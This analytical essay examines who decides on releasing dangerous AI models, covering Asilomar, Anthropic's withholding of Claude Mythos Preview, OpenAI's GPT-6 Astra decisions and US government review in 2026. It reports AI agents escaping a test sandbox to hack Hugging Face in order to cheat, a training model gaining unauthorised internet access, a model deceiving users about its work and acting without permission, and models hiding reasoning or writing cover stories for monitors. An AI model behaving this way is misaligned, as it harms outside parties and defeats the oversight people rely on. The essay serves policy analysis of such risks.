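In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the modified bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to halt two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and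 joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They could not enforce the halt, but researchers largely complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They sorted experiments into four classes of estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment, without trying to calculate a probability of disaster to compare with a limit. Minimal-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, while high-risk ones called for airlocks, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, protective clothing and showers on leaving. As a biological barrier, they added the use of bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory, which researchers still had to develop. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained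 off limits.

Graded containment let scientists learn from low-risk experiments before attempting riskier ones, and the rules could be loosened or tightened as evidence came in. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from 1978 as the feared harms did not appear. This approach was not possible for the Trinity test, because nobody could test on a small scale whether a fire in the atmosphere would spread.

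The biologists were also more open than the physicists had been, publishing their worries and inviting journalists. But they kept the decision to themselves, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for thinking about the consequences of their work, but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In his view they were making public policy in private. Over the next few years Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, so guidelines that scientists had largely designed continued to govern it.

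## The developer decides: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote rules for a whole field of research, an AI company decides about its own product, often before anyone outside has seen it, and earns money if it releases it. In 2026, two companies nevertheless held back models they had already built. In April, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. OpenAI slowed and restricted GPT-6 Astra in August and September, then dropped its plan to release the model's successor. Both companies published their reasons, so outsiders can compare their decisions with the evidence.

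### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview looked unusually capable during training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. The review went well, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

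Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, without human help. The model found them in every major operating system and web browser, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This is firmer evidence than most capability tests provide, because other programmers can reproduce a flaw and repair it, as they did with the one in OpenBSD. It was much less clear how attackers would use such a tool, or whether filters on a public version would stop them.

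Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, on terms that allow only cybersecurity work. Selling the model generally, even with filters, would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and defenders need time to write patches and get people to install them. Anthropic could also have kept the model for its own staff, but most of the software flaws would then have remained for somebody else to find.

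Outside groups, some of them government bodies, tested the model for risks of cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic considered their results but made the decision itself. It also chose which organisations would get the model first. A hospital or small software firm outside the programme had to rely on the partners to repair the programs it used.

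Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low and that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but it acknowledged that some of the evidence had become weak. The model did so well on many scored tests that they no longer put a useful upper limit on its capabilities, so Anthropic had to rely on past trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust the monitoring of written reasoning too much. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, which was its threshold for automated research, but it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model.

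Anthropic also had to interpret its own rules. One threshold covers models that can significantly help certain groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, because they make such groups more productive in general. It set this reading aside as irrelevant to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the policy. One trial supported the narrower reading, since none of the biology PhD graduates who used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic's interpretation may well be right, but Anthropic also wrote the rule and tested the model.

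In June, Anthropic gave selected partners a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and sold the public a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, which was later suspended. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic warned that these safeguards were imperfect. The public had waited about two months for a model of this class.

### What became of the promise to pause

None of Anthropic's written commitments required it to withhold Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It was the most restrictive decision the company had yet made about a finished model, but because it was discretionary, Anthropic could have reversed it without breaking its policy.

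Anthropic's policy had once been stricter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how early policies by leading developers set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to determine, for each kind of threat, whether a model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

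Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but the new policy puts more weight on regular Risk Reports, which give an overall judgement of the danger from all its models. Outsiders can hold a company to a yes-or-no threshold more easily than to an overall judgement. But when tests no longer give yes-or-no answers, as with Mythos Preview, a threshold can imply more certainty than anyone has.

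There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on a lead. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for several months before anyone else builds an equally dangerous model. If a company with no lead stops alone, its rivals develop the dangerous capability just as soon. The company also loses customers and perhaps staff, and leaves the most advanced work to competitors who may take less care. As competitors catch up, a promise that binds only one company therefore harms that company more and achieves less.

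But if three companies are equally advanced, each can reason in this way and none will pause, so the promise lapses when the race is closest. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. The argument works best for dangers that arise once anyone has a certain capability. It works less well for accidents during a company's own training and testing, because the company can prevent those by stopping a hazardous run, whatever its rivals do.

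OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, though AiNews quotes a condition that OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing what its rivals were doing, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

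### OpenAI "cannot rule out" a critical capability

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

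A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for further tests to confirm the danger, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing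 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place.

Anthropic had already taken similar precautions against a different danger. In April, it found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied strong filters anyway.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody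 had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The published examples cover fewer systems than the "many" in the first Critical condition, so OpenAI either had further evidence or read its rule cautiously.

OpenAI released Astra that month but limited its most advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to a wider programme for defenders. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. On tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses other filters and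 watches for suspicious accounts, so the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. Researchers gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero attempts in *n* independent tests is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so even 300 clean tests could not rule out a rate of 1%. Astra may also have recognised that some of the tasks were tests.

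As a second line of defence, OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions and stops actions that look unauthorised. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures how easy each model is to monitor during training and before release. It hopes future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitors, but a model that never triggers them could also be evading them, which was METR's worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors.

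### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer acts as if a danger exists until there is good enough evidence that it does not. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, H the harm to expect if it does and nobody takes precautions, and C the cost of the precautions. Suppose that the precautions would prevent a share *s* of the harm. The developer pays C even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so precautions are worth taking when C < *p* × *s* × H, which is the same as

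p > C / (sH)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm worth 200 times C, the cost of precautions for one model, and precautions would prevent half of that harm. Precautions are then justified if *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1%. If 5 in 100 such models are dangerous, precautions for all 100 cost 100C and leave harm worth 500C, for a total of 600C, compared with 1,000C without precautions. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, the precautions cost more than they save.

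Taken literally, "cannot rule out" has no such threshold and would apply to every model, because no test reduces *p* to zero. OpenAI invoked it only after strong test results and expert assessments. In its 7 August statement, OpenAI did not say how low the probability would have had to be for it to rule out the danger, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious the rule is.

The rule gives developers a reason to test well. If a developer had to take precautions only after somebody proved a danger, it would have a reason not to look very hard. When uncertainty triggers the precautions, good evidence of safety lets the developer proceed. This incentive works only as long as developers can get good evidence. As more models reach the top scores on the available tests, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangers. They will then have to take precautions with nearly every model, invent better tests,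 or quietly accept weaker evidence.

Caution delayed work on Astra and took extra computing power, although the July breach of Hugging Face, another company, accounts for some of this. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many internal projects involving Astra stopped until staff had moved them to more secure systems. This included safety research, though OpenAI gave it priority in the move. OpenAI said this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

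After release, the safeguards could interrupt users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For some users, a false alarm would stop a task altogether.

A missed danger would have done far more harm to other people. If OpenAI had assumed that Astra was below the Critical level, it could have released a tool for breaking into well-protected systems, and the operators of those systems would have suffered the damage. They would have had no say in the estimate of *p*, and nobody can undo a successful attack. By OpenAI's later assessment, the first judgement was not a false alarm. But one correct alarm does not show that the rule has the right threshold, since a company that treated every model as Critical would also have been right about Astra.

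In cybersecurity, the better a model is at finding serious flaws, the more dangerous it is and the more defenders lose by waiting for it, because the flaws it would have found stay unrepaired. This helps to explain why both companies gave selected defenders access first. The approach depends on attackers not obtaining the model and on defenders repairing flaws faster than rivals produce a comparable one.

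### Testing and training can cause harm too

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Astra was not involved. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. In Anthropic's own testing, Claude models had hacked three companies while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

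So a developer can expose strangers to harm before it decides whether to release a model. It has a reason to switch safeguards off during testing, because it cannot measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks if the model refuses them. Both release decisions depended partly on evidence from models with fewer restrictions than the public versions. As testers draw out more of a model's dangerous capabilities, the developer has to rely more on the test's containment.

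OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, those products were better protected against it than the company's own laboratory. OpenAI had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test or training run in which a model could use tools. Even in ordinary use by staff, a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to the model before restoring it to a limited group.

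The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has built a central switch that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The switch limits the damage only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem.

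### GPT-6.1 Astra and the safety case

OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Within a month, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Good alignment results for one version did not carry over to the next, which is a reason to make the decision again for each version.

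Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. He may be right, since a product that misreports its own work is hard to sell. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored cancellation, so the case is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a popular, profitable model whose danger fell mainly on other people. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

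In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics welcomed the decision but not the way it was made. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight, because such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

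On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI proposed a more demanding procedure for the future in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

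Industries with serious safety risks have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI proposes making this case earlier, at the stage where a breach like the one in July might begin, and placing the burden of proof on those who want a training run to continue.

OpenAI called full safety cases a "north star", a goal it was still working towards. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A case for a new model has to cover abilities nobody has seen yet, whereas an engineer can base a case for a new aircraft partly on how metal and engines are known to fail. thezvi thought the plan would put the industry far ahead of its current practice if OpenAI carried it out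 in full, but did not know whether it would be enough.

Some of it was in force by November. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that every research job in which models act as agents must have a link to an approved safety case. OpenAI still grants that approval itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A company that writes and approves its own safety cases can still catch mistakes this way, especially if the reviewers are independent of the team that wants to proceed, but it cannot establish whether people outside the company would accept the remaining risk.

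### The staff dispute over internal models

By late November, people inside both companies were questioning whether to release more powerful models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than those on sale and had proved hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. The sources were anonymous, and their number does not show how common these views were among the two companies' thousands of employees. But some of them had direct knowledge of the models, which almost no outside critic has.

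They disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could still solve the control problem. Others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies or to stop training new ones. Another suggestion was to give outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics instead of the full model.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

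The events of July support Anthropic's reply, since the Hugging Face attack came from inside a developer's own testing. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview also makes little sense unless internal use carries a risk. But the reply does not rule out that release adds danger. An internal model has fewer users, none of them from the public, and the company can switch it off. After release, millions of people may use the same model, including some who want to misuse it. A developer that both keeps a model internal and guards it closely is in a better position than one that does only one of these.

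Keeping models internal would also deny outsiders most opportunities to find faults, while the company would keep the model's full abilities for itself and could use them to build the next one. A narrower product, such as a mathematics service that releases only proofs Lean has accepted, would share some of the benefit and might be easier to check. But the company would still be running the full model behind the product, and Business Today notes researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

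Ending training would remove the risk of accidents in future runs, but not the risk from models that already exist. If only one company stopped, its rivals would continue. Employees who favour stopping may accept this because they think their employer should not itself create something it cannot control. Several told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety or no longer understood how serious the danger was.

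### Knowledge, speed and consent

There are good reasons to leave at least the first decision to the developer. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the evaluations and announced it the next day, faster than any legislature could have acted. The developer's staff can also examine earlier versions of a model, its training data, its raw reasoning and versions without safeguards, and they can stop a run while it is going wrong. An outside body that had to wait for a finished product would miss the stage at which the July breach occurred.

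A developer may know more about its model than anyone else and still not know enough. Anthropic discovered weaknesses in its evaluation after it had begun using Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the attack on Hugging Face. Even a perfectly informed company would have a conflict of interest, because it would receive most of the income from a release and might lose customers, staff and its position in the race if it delayed. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2026, now also has public investors who may dislike delay.

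Both developers behaved better in 2026 than a pure cynic would have predicted. Anthropic held back its most capable model even though its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI accepted weeks of delay and the loss of a planned release. OpenAI has also pledged to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". The pledge's weakness is that OpenAI will decide case by case what counts as "unacceptable", perhaps under pressure from a rival.

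Independent evaluators could reduce the information gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, after signing a White House accord on AI safety, agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that a model could secretly work against its developers. This access goes well beyond testing a finished model. Their reports will make it harder for OpenAI to hide bad news, though ITPro does not mention any power to stop a run or a release.

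Better information also doesn't make up for a lack of consent. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and people who depend on vulnerable software had no say in who should receive Mythos Preview. Developers cannot ask everyone before every training run, and most companies impose some risk on strangers. But a public authority has usually set limits on that risk, whereas in these cases the companies largely set their own.

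OpenAI no longer claims this authority for the largest decisions. It has written that whether and how to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. According to InfoCom, they did not say how anyone would enforce such a limit or what part governments would play.

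## The government decides: United States review of AI models in 2026

A government, unlike a developer, can hold back models from competing companies. During 2026 the United States government began to influence which AI models the public received and when. No federal law required models to be approved before release, and President Donald Trump's administration wanted to keep regulation light, so officials relied mostly on requests. Of the seven steps in the table, only the June export-control directive was an order a developer had to obey.

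| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force | Who could refuse, in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | White House objects to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview | An objection, with no known order behind it | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Binds federal agencies, but developers take part voluntarily | Any developer |
| 12 June | Export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binds Anthropic | Only the government, which could refuse a licence |
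| Late June | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | A request | OpenAI |
| August | Government tests 30 days before release | A request | Any developer |
| 29 September | White House Accord on company controls and audits | A voluntary promise | Any company |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials | Puts no duty on developers | Does not apply |

### From an objection to an executive order

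According to Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic tried to give Mythos Preview to more organisations than its first 50 or so partners. In early May, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, possibly run by intelligence and cybersecurity officials. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) pointed out that such a review would not necessarily stop a model from going on sale. Some officials spoke of a stricter system, an "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them.

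Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (Magnolia Tribune, 2026).

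He signed a similar order on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model, which the final version cut to 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The procedure has four stages:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may submit a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether it crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
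3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. It also gives no specifics on safety testing, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted. It states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, so the White House's earlier objection had not lasted long.

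### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, a few days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. Mills (2026) explains in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the directive was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

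The directive concerned foreigners and, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, did not order a general shutdown. But an online service rarely knows its users' nationality, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government that there was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without bypassing safeguards. This account comes from the company with the most to lose.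 Outsiders have no official version to compare it with because, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, the Commerce Department never publicly explained its concern.

Government bodies, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually. It aimed to limit what attackers could gain from narrow bypasses, make universal ones hard to develop, and detect attackers quickly. It argued that recalling every model with even one narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases across the industry. If the government was applying that rule, the argument is sound, because no developer is known to have a model without such weaknesses.

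On 26 June the government allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither side said what had changed technically. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect risks better, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity.

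During the suspension, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI complied, but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". It had the legal right to refuse, but doing so was harder because it had just seen a government letter take a rival's main product offline the same evening.

### Unpublished tests and a voluntary accord

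The June order required agencies to design the testing framework by 1 August. In early August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House had still not published it by 10 September. Semafor reports that the administration discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People who spoke to Politico said it would apply only to top-tier American products. A lower-tier American model, or a foreign model with abilities similar to the top American ones, could therefore reach users without the test.

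On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord, promising to set up internal and external reviews of their technology. The promise had few deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance. Neither the auditor nor the government can stop a release under these commitments.

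In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not limit the group to systems that surpass humans. In November, the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. Bringing senior officials together may speed up decisions, but to refuse a release they would still need a new law or an existing power such as export control.

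### Approval without a standard

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, argued in late June that the government had created a licensing system while denying that it had. His essay, *What Should Be Done*, appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

Ball objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Even officials, he argued, did not seem to know which safety standards or practices would make them comfortable with the general release of a model as capable as Mythos. He therefore expected them to refuse every request until a standard existed.

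If a developer may release a model when the evidence meets a standard, but nobody has set the standard, the default answer decides every case. This is a problem whether or not officials are cautious, since a default of "no" blocks harmless models and a default of "yes" lets dangerous ones go on sale. The review that the White House was considering in May leaned towards "yes", because officials could have examined a model without their findings having any consequence. In June the answer was "no". Under either default, better tests would have made no difference, and developers would have had little reason to improve their safeguards to win approval.

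Ball's prediction was too strong. The government approved Fable 5 within days of his essay, without publishing a standard, and releases continued under the August framework. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, by mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models, and Google had released two models. Officials either had a classified standard by then or were deciding case by case.

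Officials who have no standard to apply may approve a model for reasons that have little to do with the model itself. Politico reported three concessions by Anthropic. Two of them, cooperation on future releases and reports of malicious activity, concern the company's future conduct and are not evidence that Fable 5 was any safer on 30 June than on 12 June. Tom Brown, another co-founder, had also reportedly replaced Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as its lead negotiator. Negotiation may have produced a sensible result, but it favours companies with good access to officials and gives other developers no standard to build to.

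Nobody can yet define safety in full, but a usable standard could cover one danger and set the pass mark in advance. For example, a model might pass if a team of independent experts fails to get working attacks out of it in 1,000 hours. Anthropic used a comparative standard for Fable 5, arguing that its safeguards brought the risk down to about that of models already on sale. Testers can measure relative risk more easily than safety in the abstract, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each generation could be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten generations would be about 2.6 times the starting level.

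Ball doubted that officials would soon produce a good standard, and thought one written in June might be irrelevant by September. That is a reason to give a standard an expiry date and revise it often. A company that has to meet an outdated rule can at least show where the rule is wrong.

### Whether people learn safety only through wide use

Ball also argues that nobody can work out what good AI safety looks like without experience. He says people could not have invented today's cybersecurity practices when software was new, because they had not yet seen how it would fail. He accepts that it was probably prudent to release Fable 5 with very tight restrictions, but he thinks Anthropic could have loosened them quickly, without losing safety, by watching how very large numbers of people used the model. The suspension cut short Anthropic's chance to learn from that use.

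Simple statistics support part of this. If a failure happens at a rate *r* per use, testers need about 3/*r* independent uses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bypass that works once in 1,000 conversations should appear within about 3,000. A failure that happens once in 100 million uses would take about 300 million, which no team of testers could carry out by hand. Wide use may be the only realistic way to find such rare failures.

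The same calculation shows that the argument fails when the rare failure is a catastrophe, because the event that reveals it is also the harm that people wanted to prevent. A clean record also helps less than one might expect. As with Astra's clean tests, *n* uses without a catastrophe are still consistent with a true rate of 3/*n*, so there could be about three catastrophes in the next *n* uses. That risk may be acceptable when a failure means an incorrect tax form, but not when it could mean an epidemic.

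Semafor compares AI with early aviation, where it took decades of new rules and better technology to make flying safe. Crashes killed the people on board, but others survived to study them and build better aircraft. If people lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI, they might not get another chance. Semafor observes that, for anyone who takes this danger seriously, AI is the first technology that humanity cannot safely learn about by trial and error. Ball's example does not address that concern because it involves restrictions on users, where most mistakes are small and a company can correct them.

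A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to recall than a medicine already in people's homes, and far easier than a model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic removed Fable 5 on the evening it received the directive, from a service that it said had hundreds of millions of users. But a recall prevents only future use, so it cannot undo a break-in at a hospital or delete instructions for a weapon that someone has already copied.

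Developers can also learn from a model's use without releasing it to everyone at once. The report that led to the suspension came from one partner company. Releasing a model to 200 organisations, then to a few thousand, and then to everyone would reveal the common failures while fewer people were exposed to them. This resembles the graded containment that biologists agreed at Asilomar. Ball has good grounds to reply that small groups cannot supply data on the scale he thinks necessary, and that they gain an advantage over everyone else. His argument therefore justifies widening access as experience accumulates, but not using the public to find out whether a model can cause a disaster. Evidence about that has to come from isolated tests and close monitoring.

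### What the executive brings to the decision

Some secrecy is reasonable. The NSA knows more than any developer about which hostile states are attacking which systems, and with what tools. If it published its tests, attackers would learn which abilities it fears most, and developers could train their models to pass them.

The government also has legal authority that it can use quickly. The Commerce Department can write to any American developer, so if the government treats them all alike, a company that pauses need not fall behind its American rivals.

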